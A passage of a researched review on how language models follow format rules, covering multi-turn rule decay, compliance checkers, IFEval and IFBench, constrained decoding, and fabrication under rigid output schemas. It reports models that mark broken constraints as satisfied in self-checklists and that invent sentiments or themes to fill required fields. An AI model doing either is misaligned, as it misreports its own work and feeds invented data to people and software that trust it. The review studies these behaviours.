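None of the three kinds of instruction in Meta's Ghost Attention data concerns the form of a question. The same recipe would have worked for "ask only yes/no questions", and the model's success with haiku, which wasn't in the data either, suggests that some of the benefit spreads to rules about form. But a persona or a language affects every reply, while a rule about questions matters only when the assistant is the one asking. Ordinary chat data probably has few dialogues where the assistant interviews the user, so Meta would have had to create them for a fairly unusual use.

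Adding the rule probably wouldn't have stopped the padding. At best, Ghost Attention makes a model follow an instruction as well on turn 20 as it did on turn 1. If the sampled replies open with "Great!" even with the instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to keep doing so.

### How small lapses add up

A high rate of obedience per turn can still mean that most conversations contain a violation. If a model follows its rule on 95 percent of turns and the turns are independent, the chance of a clean 20-turn dialogue is

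$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To keep 95 percent of such dialogues clean, the model would have to follow the rule on about 99.7 percent of turns.

The share of dialogues without a violation depends heavily on whether violations are independent. If they all fall in the same 5 percent of dialogues, and every turn in those dialogues breaks the rule, then 95 percent of dialogues are clean. If every dialogue has exactly one violation, none are clean. The rate per turn is 95 percent in every case, so a developer can't tell from that figure alone how many users will see the rule broken.

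### Fifty turns under a rule

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how rule-following fades over 50-turn conversations. They extracted rules from real 2023 chat logs, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns", and kept 1,446 after removing any that models follow without being told, that suit too few tasks, or that judges disagree about. A simulated user with a profession and daily routine then asked 50 everyday questions, and a language model judged whether each reply followed the rules in force.

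The tests covered ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the first turn to the last.

| Rules in force | Average drop, all models | Drop, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One, then more up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

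When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. The models could still follow a new rule on turn 41, so the conversation's length isn't the whole problem. The distance between the rule and the reply seems to lower accuracy. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, which distance alone doesn't explain.

Truncation may have caused some of the decline. When a conversation outgrew a model's maximum length, the software kept only a sliding window of it, which in the single-rule condition could exclude the rule. Truncation can't explain the last row of the table, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old and average accuracy still fell by 27 percent.

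The judge also wrongly rejected 11.5 percent of the rule-following replies in a test on replies written to obey or break a rule, so a model that always obeyed would score only about 88 percent. This error makes the absolute scores too low, but it can't produce a decline if its rate stays constant.

The results apply only loosely to yes/no rules. The simulated users asked open-ended questions, and a rule stayed in the pool only if it suited at least 70 percent of the sampled tasks, so "answer only yes or no" would probably have been excluded. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is also not Google's flagship model, and stronger models may follow a rule for longer.

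### Restating a rule while breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models break old rules because they lose track of them. Seven models, most from early 2026, each received research briefs with five to eight hard constraints, such as resource limits, and wrote a proposal for each brief. The user then pushed for improvements over several turns with messages like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

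After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints. The question never appeared in the main conversation, so it couldn't remind the model of them there. The last restatements were 97.3 percent accurate overall, and many of the errors came from replies that hit a length limit. *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) used a similar branching method to test whether a model kept its assigned persona over eight rounds.

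The final proposals often broke the same constraints, though the measured rate depended heavily on which model judged them. Kruthof counted the runs that restated the brief correctly but failed to satisfy at least one constraint in full. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share ran from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ran from 42.1 percent, again for GPT-5.4, to 98.7 percent for a model other than Llama.

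These failures are less severe than the rates suggest, because Opus classed about nine in ten as stretching a constraint rather than plainly violating it. But the increase under pressure looks real. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7 percent of proposals written in one go and 36.6 percent of those written under pressure.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for this, since the brief was still in the text and the conversations were short. Violations also rose too suddenly for gradual forgetting. When Opus re-scored the early turns of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's runs, the share breaking a constraint was 42.1 percent after the first reply, 78.9 percent after the second and 86.8 percent after the fifth. Most of the increase came with the first push for improvement, and there was no such jump when the user just wrote "Continue". The same Gemini model did best on SEQUOR, where users asked everyday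 questions and didn't push for anything.

A user who says "Add one more component" may have decided that the original limits matter less, so some of what Kruthof counts as non-compliance could be a sensible reading of the latest request. But the five commercial models openly renegotiated a constraint in only two of the 282 cases where the judge found they had broken it.

Kruthof calls this pattern "knows but violates", but "knows" is too strong, because a model can restate a brief by copying text that is still in the conversation. The prompts also asked the models to end the proposal with a checklist of the constraints. Up to 229 of the 282 broken constraints appeared in the checklists, and the models marked 223 of those as satisfied and none as broken. So having Baichuan-chat-13B repeat its yes/no rule wouldn't show that it understood the rule. A better test would be to have it classify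 particular questions.

Reminders helped some models. Kruthof had the models review the brief twice during the conversation. The rate fell from 55.4 to 36.0 percent for Qwen3-235B but barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B, staying above 92 percent.

### Does reasoning training make it worse?

Many recent models have had reasoning training, which teaches them to write out intermediate steps before replying, often by rewarding correct final answers in maths and code. This could help a model follow a format rule, because it can restate the rule and check a draft against it. It could also hurt, because a reward for correctness doesn't cover format, and the steps put a lot of text between the rule and the reply.

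The results so far in 2026 give only weak evidence either way about the effect of reasoning. Borisov and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning and got nearly the same excess length, 89.8 and 86.8 characters, a difference well within the margin of error. They counted only the text that users see. On SEQUOR's random mix of rules, only two models stayed above 70 percent accuracy throughout, including Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which replies without reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, which does reason, fell below 70 percent, but it also differs from the Qwen model in almost every other way.

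Canaverde and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-235B as judges of whether a reply follows a rule. The reasoning version was right 93.15 percent of the time and the other version 91.5 percent. Reasoning may make a model slightly better at spotting violations, but Kruthof's results suggest that a model that can spot a violation won't necessarily avoid it. A fair test of whether reasoning helps a model follow rules would vary only the reasoning training in one model and count broken rules.

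### Which cause fits the riverboat games?

No experiment has shown that any of these causes produced the failures in the *LatEval* transcripts. A learned opening style best fits Llama2-chat-70B, which padded its answers from the first reply. Fading doesn't fit either model, because it would make failures appear later in the conversation. Baichuan-chat-13B asked its forbidden questions before its permitted ones.

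Researchers could test the idea about opening style by running the puzzles on Llama 2 after each stage of training to see when the padding appears. Meta released the base model and the finished chat model but not the reward model, so outsiders can't check whether opening with "Great!" raised the reward score.

### Training on rules that code can check

The obvious fix is to reward obedience directly. A program can check whether a reply contains only "yes" or "no", and reinforcement learning can use a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This reward doesn't depend on annotators' preferences. In the formula for the ideal solution, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, the reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of obeying by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that followed the rule 5 percent of the time would end up following it 99.9 percent of the time.

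The model has to follow the rule occasionally before training can reward it for doing so. If it follows the rule once in 100 tries and the developers sample eight replies per prompt, about 92 percent of prompts produce no reply that follows it. Fine-tuning the model on a few good examples first can help avoid this problem. The reward also has to include correctness, or the model can earn the full reward by replying "No" to everything.

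The method doesn't guarantee that the gains carry over to rules outside the training set. A model could earn the same reward by learning to follow rules about form in general or by learning separate tricks for counting words, avoiding commas and so on. To find out which it learned, developers have to test it with constraints they kept out of the training data, which is the idea behind the IFBench test.

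Code can also check only a narrow range of rules, a limitation that Canaverde and colleagues criticize in earlier tests. It can't reliably check a rule like "All responses must be snarky." "Ask only yes/no questions" has the same problem, because a question can start like a yes/no question without being one. A language model could do the checking instead, but it would make errors. SEQUOR's judge, for example, would withhold the reward from roughly one in nine replies that followed the rule.

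### What obeying can cost

Obeying a format rule can make a reply worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models 40 questions that call for a full explanation, and added trivial bans, such as on commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models mostly obeyed, but when judges compared each reply with one written without the ban, they rated it between 14 and 48 percent less comprehensive, depending on the model. In one example from the paper, a ban on commas cut a reply by Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

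Banning only the preamble, the first few words of a reply, also made replies less comprehensive. Qwen 2.5 7B's replies shrank from 448 words to 113 and lost 40 percent of their comprehensiveness, while Llama 3.1 8B's lost 17.6 percent. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that an opener like "Certainly!" triggers a long, structured reply that the model learned in chat training, and that without the opener the model gives a short one.

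The evidence that chat training is involved is fairly good. The same bans had small and inconsistent effects on base models from the same families, and Qwen's base model improved slightly. The chat models could also write long replies that obeyed the bans. In an experiment with two of the bans, Llama 3.1 8B's replies kept 49 percent of their usual length when the ban came with the question, but 96 percent when the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 13 and 59 percent.

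Some of the loss is debatable, since a user who asks for no preamble may prefer a shorter, less comprehensive reply. To show that the replies lost content and not just words, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues listed the factual claims in each unrestricted reply and found only 49.8 percent of them in the restricted one. However, a second unrestricted reply to the same question would also miss some of those claims, so the rule doesn't account for the whole gap. The models are also small or old by current standards, and the largest is Llama 3.3 70B.

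The loss in quality is easy to miss when replies are scored one at a time. When a judge scored Llama 3.1 8B's replies this way, quality seemed to drop by only 3.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent when the same judge saw the two replies side by side. A developer who rewards obedience and checks quality one reply at a time could therefore make a model more obedient but less useful without noticing.

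None of this matters much for a rule that permits only "yes" or "no", since the reply is meant to be short, but it could matter for a model playing a puzzle. Llama2-chat-70B's "Great" may have been filler, or it may have helped set up the question that followed. Anyone with the released weights could test this by banning the word and checking whether the questions get worse.

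## How yes/no compliance is checked and enforced

Rewarding a model for following a yes/no rule, or publishing its compliance rate, requires a way to check whether replies follow the rule. Even for "answer only yes or no", different checkers give different results. An exact match accepts only the strings "Yes" and "No". A loose text pattern accepts any reply containing "yes" or "no" as a separate word. A judge model takes the rule and the reply as input and labels the reply as compliant or not. The table shows how each checker would treat four invented replies, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

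| Reply | Exact match | Loose pattern | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | pass | pass | pass |
| "Yes." | fail | pass | pass |
| "Sure! Yes, because..." | fail | pass | fail |
| "It depends" | fail | fail | fail |
| Compliance rate | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Exact match gives the right rate for software that can't handle the full stop in "Yes.", though one line of code to strip punctuation would remove the problem. The loose pattern measures whether the reply contains an answer. It can also record the wrong answer. "There is no way to tell" contains "no", so the pattern would count an abstention as a negative answer. The judge's verdict depends on its instructions. If a developer asks it only whether the reply gives a yes or no answer, "Sure! Yes, because..." passes too.

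These differences can be large. In the self-published book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used three answer-finding programs to score the same saved replies by the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37 percent accuracy, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87 percent. Looking for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59 percent, because the program sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

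A judge model can be less accurate than a text pattern. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested ways to sort chat models' replies to survey questions into the available options. String matching got 55 percent right. The small model Mistral-7B got 35 percent right without examples and 72 percent with four. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 96 percent with 80 labelled replies and 99 percent with 1,000. A current model would probably need less help, but the only way to know is to compare its labels with some made by hand.

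### Strict and loose scores in IFEval

The best-known test of checkable rules is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts with 25 types of rule, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, and a short program checks each type. One type restricts the answer to a list of options. One such prompt asks whether Pikachu is one of the Avengers and tells the model to think out loud, then answer "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." Since the model may write its thoughts first, a checker has to look for the fixed sentence inside a longer reply, so passing this prompt doesn't show that a model can answer with one word and stop.

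IFEval reports a strict score and a loose one. The strict check runs on the reply as written. The loose check runs on eight versions of the reply and passes it if any of them passes:

$$\text{loose}(r) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} \text{strict}\big(f_t(r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reply, each $f_t$ is an edit to it, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. One edit leaves the reply unchanged, and the others delete the asterisks used for bold and italics, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these.

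With an exact match, the loose check for "answer only yes or no" would pass a response with "Sure!" on its own line above "Yes". It would fail "Sure! Yes" on a single line, because deleting the first line also deletes the answer. It would also pass a "Yes" with a one-line explanation underneath, even though the explanation breaks the rule. Zhou and colleagues warn about such false passes and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

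In 2023, GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.89 percent of prompts on the strict check and 79.30 percent on the loose one. Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 43.07 and 46.95 percent. The small differences suggest that removable openers and closers caused few of the failures. Counting individual rules instead of whole prompts raised GPT-4's strict score to 83.57 percent. An "IFEval score" can therefore be any of four numbers, since it can be strict or loose and counted by prompt or by rule. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only the strict score by prompt.

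### Rules that models haven't practised

By 2025 many models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained on IFEval's 25 types of rule. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of rule. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on it.

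Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the IFEval rules. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but they also deliberately chose hard rules for IFBench. One requires alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, which would be difficult even with practice. The difference between IFEval and IFBench scores therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on other checkable rules raised its IFBench score from 28.9 to about 45 percent, which shows that some of the skill carries over.

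One IFBench rule, which is close to a yes/no constraint, requires the model to answer with one of the listed options and no explanation. The published results include it only in a "format" category, alongside rules about emoji and nested brackets, so they don't show how often models obey it.

The IFBench scores are from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) has more recent results for another format rule. It tested six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on replying in JSON, a text format that programs can read, or in one of three markup formats. Averaged over the four formats, 55.7 percent of replies were valid. These formats are much easier to get wrong than a single word, so the failure rate for yes/no answers should be lower.

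### Checking a yes/no question

The rule for questions is harder to check because a question's first word doesn't reliably show whether it is a yes/no question. A program that accepted only questions starting with words such as "is", "did", "was" or "can" would reject "The captain was drunk?", which is a valid yes/no question, and accept "Can you tell me what happened?", to which "yes" is a useless reply.

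Rejecting every question that contains "or" would wrongly exclude some yes/no questions. "Was anyone hurt or killed?" asks for a yes or no, while "Did it happen by day or by night?" has much the same grammar but asks for a choice. A reader tells them apart by knowing that a boat sinks either by day or by night, but that the sinking may not have hurt or killed anyone.

Benchmarks with rules about meaning generally use a judge model. *LIFT* (2026) describes ComplexBench, which scores replies by using coded rules and GPT-4 to answer yes/no questions about them. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses code to check IFEval and IFBench, and GPT-4o-mini to check instructions that code can't verify.

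A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose it passes a share $s$ of the questions that obey the rule and a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true compliance rate is $c$, the measured rate $m$ is

$$m = cs + (1-c)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

The SEQUOR judge wrongly rejected 11.5 percent of obedient replies, so the share it accepted was $s = 0.885$. With a hypothetical $f$ of 0.05, the share of disobedient replies it accepts, a measured compliance rate of 80 percent implies a true rate of about 90 percent. The correction works only if the judge's error rates hold for the model under test. The judge would probably make more errors on a model that asks many questions containing "or" than on one that doesn't.

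### Reading the answer from the first token

Software can also get a yes or no without using the reply's text. It runs the model once, compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, and records the more likely one. This takes little compute and always produces an answer. However, the result can differ from what the model would have written, because a reply that begins with "Sure" could go on to give either answer or neither.

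Wang and colleagues measured how often a chat model's most likely first letter differs from the option its written reply chooses. They gave six models multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues from OpinionQA, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. For the opinion questions, they used four versions of the instructions. One just asked the model to select an option, one also told it to give only a single letter, one told it to start with a letter, and one included a sample answer.

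On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate reached 66.2 percent for Llama2-7b-Chat and fell to 13.3 percent for Llama2-70b-Chat. Stricter wording usually reduced the rate, but including the sample answer often raised it. The sample ended in "Answer: C", and when it was included, C was Llama2-70b-Chat's most likely first letter about 85 percent of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

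Refusals caused many of the mismatches. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4 percent of the opinion questions, the highest rate of any model, and every question in an MMLU subject about moral scenarios. The 70-billion-parameter version refused fewer than 10 percent of the opinion questions. A first-token reading can record a refusal as an opinion, although a user would have seen only the refusal.

Llama2-7b-Chat's mismatch rate on MMLU, where the instruction was to give only a single letter, is also 51.4%. The two figures measure different things, and the match may be a coincidence.

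| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring underrated every model in the table, and *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers generally scored higher on MMLU. The difference in accuracy greatly understates how often the two methods disagree. For Llama2-7b-Chat, they disagreed on half the questions but differed by only 6 points in accuracy, because in many of those cases both answers were wrong.

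These are all old models, but Verma found a larger effect in a newer one. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored 77.20 percent when it wrote its answers and 21.10 percent when the software read the first token of a chat reply. Guessing among the four options would be expected to score 25 percent. The difference was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

Reading probabilities can still work. Qwen3-14B scored 75.80 percent when Verma used probabilities with a plain prompt of worked examples, where the answer naturally came next. The method fails when the software reads probabilities at a position where the model wasn't about to answer. For a yes/no question, a developer could start the model's reply with "Answer:" and read the probabilities for the next token, then compare a sample of the results with freely written replies.

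### Blocking every other token

Constrained decoding makes the model write its answer in the required form. At each step, the software works out which tokens the format allows after the text so far. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and draws from those. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rescaled probability of a token $s_t$ as

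$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

where $P(s_t)$ is the model's own probability for the token given the text so far, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise, and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply. The numbers are invented.

| First token | Model's probability | After blocking |
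|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.62 | 0 |
| "Based" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| "No" | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Here $Z_1 = 0.03$, so "Yes" gets $0.02/0.03$, or 67 percent. After "Yes" or "No", the format allows only the end-of-reply token. Every reply now obeys the rule, but "Yes" and "No" together had only 3 percent of the original probability. A model that gave "Yes" 0.65 and "No" 0.32 would have almost the same probabilities after this step. A user couldn't tell the two models apart, but a developer could by recording $Z_1$ with each answer.

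The blocked replies may also have mostly given the opposite answer. Suppose 80 percent of the replies starting with "Sure" and 90 percent of those starting with "Based" would have ended up answering no, and the ones starting with "I" would have said "I can't tell". Without blocking, the model would have answered no 69 percent of the time and yes 16 percent, but with blocking it answers yes 67 percent of the time.

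A subtler flaw of blocking one token at a time is that it ignores how likely the model is to finish in the required form, which Lee and colleagues call myopic. Suppose the model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.02 and then stops 10 percent of the time, and starts with "No" with probability 0.01 and then stops 90 percent of the time. The complete reply "Yes" has probability 0.002 and the complete reply "No" has 0.009, so choosing between them in proportion would give "No" 82 percent of the time. Researchers have developed methods that approximate this for complicated formats. The calculation is easy with two possible replies, but it still ignores the content of the replies that would have started with "Sure".

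The method slows generation only slightly on current software. Verma found that enforcing JSON slowed it by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. But the method can't enforce a yes/no rule on questions. A format can require "Did" at the start and a question mark at the end, but "Did it happen by day or by night?" would still get through.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

Tam and colleagues started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, models were less accurate when they reasoned inside a JSON structure than when they reasoned freely. In *Say What You Mean* (2024), dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparisons between constrained and unconstrained replies were unfair. If the prompts also differ between the two conditions, either the prompts or the constraint could cause a drop in accuracy.

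Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without blocking, on maths, science and logic problems. Their six open-weight models averaged 61.5 percent accuracy with no format, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested one, and 55.7 percent when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but didn't restore the lost accuracy.

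Verma reached the opposite conclusion from three models and 200 maths problems:

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The claim that enforcement causes most of the performance loss depends mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points. Lee and colleagues tested more models and tasks, so their average is the better guide to a typical open-weight model. But they also found an extreme exception in OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, which lost 59.4 points on maths problems when the software enforced XML, another markup format, compared with 2.7 points when the prompt only requested it. Under enforcement, the model often gave a promise to solve the problem instead of the answer. Enforcement lowers performance only slightly on average, but the loss is occasionally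 severe, so developers should test the particular model and format.

Requesting a format may be becoming less of a problem for accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano were on average slightly more accurate with a requested format than without one. Results from three small commercial models may not hold for all current models, but they show that requesting a format doesn't always reduce accuracy.

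Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that blocking can't hurt under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, block only invalid final answers, and assume that the correct answer $Y^*$ is among the allowed ones. Its probability then becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because every $Z_t$ along the correct answer is at most 1. In their experiments, too, blocking matched or beat free generation when the prompt and expected format were the same.

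The proof is sound, but it counts an answer as correct only if it is also in the required format. Suppose the right answer in the invented example is "No". The probability of a bare "No" rises from 0.009 to 0.33, as the proof implies. But for a person who would also have accepted a chatty reply, the share of correct answers falls from 69 percent to 33 percent. Which measure is right depends on who uses the answer, since software that can only read "Yes" or "No" could not have used the chatty replies.

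Keeping the reasoning fixed also matters. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that blocking can help or hurt when it also restricts the reasoning, which may be what happened with Llama-3.1-8B.

A yes/no rule is more restrictive than most of the formats in these experiments because it doesn't allow the reasoning field that JSON can include. Lee and colleagues found that answers were most likely to turn from right to wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer than usual, with more than 40 percent changing at the extremes. They also cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a finite output format with no room for reasoning limits the kinds of problem a model can solve. These effects matter little when the model only has to look up whether a ticket is refundable, but they could matter a lot if the answer depends on several dates and fees.

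### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model work out the answer before it has to give it in the required format. Some developers put a reasoning field before the answer field in JSON. Others use two calls, the first to get an answer without format constraints and the second to convert it. A model trained to reason can also write hidden steps before its visible reply.

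Lee and colleagues compared the last two approaches, two calls and hidden reasoning, with answering directly in the format. Across 72 combinations of model, task and format, two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 and significantly worsened it in 2. Hidden reasoning improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11, though its average gain was larger (9.2 points against 6.8). Two calls are therefore safer, but they roughly double the number of tokens.

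Another method, which Nguyen and colleagues call InWriting, needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces its end-of-reply token. The software then starts blocking tokens that would break the required format, and the model adds its answer in that format. This took fewer than 15 extra tokens in their experiments.

A model that reasons first can also run out of tokens before it answers. Verma gave Qwen3-8B a limit of 256 tokens with hidden reasoning switched on. The reasoning used up the limit, the model wrote no final answer, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. Asking for shorter reasoning didn't reliably help, since a request for 256 tokens of reasoning produced 433 on average.

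Reasoning before a yes/no answer can raise $Z_1$, the probability that the model's next token is "Yes" or "No" before other tokens are blocked. Once the model has written that the fare is non-refundable and no exception applies, it might give "No" a probability of 0.97, so blocking the other tokens changes almost nothing. A low $Z_1$ at that point means the model was likely to write something else. If its reasoning ended with "the conditions don't say", blocking would still force it to answer "Yes" or "No".

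## What happens when the format has no place for "I cannot tell"

If a ticket's conditions don't mention refunds, a model asked whether the ticket is refundable can't answer honestly and also obey an "only yes or no" rule. Training can change whether the model breaks the rule or invents an answer, but it can't remove the conflict.

A reader who knows that the conditions don't answer the question can treat a forced answer as a guess, like one on a multiple-choice exam. But a program that stores the "yes" in a database puts it next to hundreds of others that do have a basis, and they all look the same. A "no" is even more ambiguous, because it could mean that the conditions rule out a refund or that they don't promise one.

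### A post with no replies

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured this conflict by keeping the input and the question fixed and changing only the format of the answer. The input was a social media post with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The question was how people had reacted. The counts can't settle that, so any definite answer was a fabrication. Thirteen models answered in three formats:

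- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON with an escape option in every field, either the value "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value
- JSON with no escape option, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote

The table shows how often each model fabricated. Each cell covers 40 trials, except that Opus 4.8 had 53 in each JSON format.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape option | JSON with required fields |
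|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer in 1 of 40 trials when it replied in prose, in none when the format included the escape option, and in all 40 when the fields were required. With required fields, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Chance can't explain a change that large, even with only 40 trials per format.

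In the JSON formats, a program scored the replies and counted any concrete value as a fabrication. The sentiment list had no option for "I cannot tell", so every reply that followed the required format counted as a fabrication. The 100 percent therefore shows that GPT-5.5 always filled in the form when it could have refused. It is weak evidence of how readily the model invents things elsewhere.

For most of the open models, the format made little difference because they fabricated nearly as often in prose. The prose results are less certain than the others because a judge model scored them, and it agreed with a second judge 93 percent of the time. Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40 percent of trials when it had the escape option and in only 12 percent when it wrote prose, so Usman's claim that all nine open models ignored the option is too strong for that model.

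### Refusing to fill in the form

The three Claude models behaved very differently. Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. Adding an escape option to every field, the usual fix, made Haiku less honest, and it fabricated answers in 58 percent of those trials. Perhaps a form triggers a refusal only when it looks impossible to fill in honestly.

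Sonnet 4.6 fabricated in 90 percent of trials with or without the option. Opus 4.8 refused the required fields in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 13 percent. Usman concludes that resistance to a bad format comes from training, not size. The results fit that conclusion, but the three models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

Refusing also causes problems, because a program that expects JSON and receives a paragraph of explanation will probably crash or discard the response. Across the whole experiment, only GPT-5.5 with the escape option produced no fabrications and no broken formats.

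### An option the model may use but doesn't

A model given a schema only in its prompt can still reply in prose. Usman used constrained decoding to force every reply from five open models to fit the schema. The models fabricated answers in 98 to 100 percent of trials when the schema had no escape option, and in all trials when "insufficient_evidence" was a permitted value.

None of the five used the escape option in any of its 40 trials for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. Qwen2.5 7B used it nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times, but only in a field for how controversial the post was. The other three never used it. (The paper's text gives a total of 203 trials, which doesn't match five models with 40 trials each, so the counts per model are the ones to trust.)

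Usman interprets this as models avoiding the option when using it would mean not giving an answer. Twelve uses by two models are weak evidence for that. Constrained decoding allows a model to output "insufficient_evidence", but doesn't make that value more probable than "positive" or "mixed", which are far more common descriptions of sentiment in ordinary text. Whatever the explanation, a model may not use an escape option even when the format permits it.

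### Where the invention ends up

Usman repeated the comparison with 20 customer support tickets. Each listed details such as priority and earlier contacts, but the message contained only a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The form had fields for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 again fabricated answers in every trial when the fields were required, and in none when it answered in prose or had an escape option.

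GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 tickets, for example by inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in only three tickets and never invented a quote, writing instead that none was available. So the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard" doesn't hold for these trials.

A model can add a disclaimer in a text field but not in a field limited to a fixed list of values. A yes/no rule amounts to a fixed list of two values with no text field beside it, so it should be at least as risky as the sentiment field. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't require yes/no answers.

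None of the Claude models fabricated on the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, and Opus returned a JSON object of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models weren't refusing indiscriminately. But Sonnet's fabrication rate was 90 percent on posts, compared with zero on tickets. The ticket form requires a customer's exact words, which may make the missing evidence harder to overlook.

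That difference is the best reason not to generalise from these numbers. They come from one independent author, Usman, who used artificial English items in two domains and reached the commercial models through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions would make the effect look smaller, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Some prompts tell the model to invent an answer. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured information from images, includes a prompt that tells the model how to fill required fields it can't extract. The model should use the schema's default value if there is one and otherwise, for a fixed list, the first value. Text fields get hash marks, which are easy to spot afterwards. But if a list has no default and begins with "yes", a model that follows the prompt enters "yes" when the information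 is missing, and that answer looks the same as one based on the image.

### Telling the model to use only what it has

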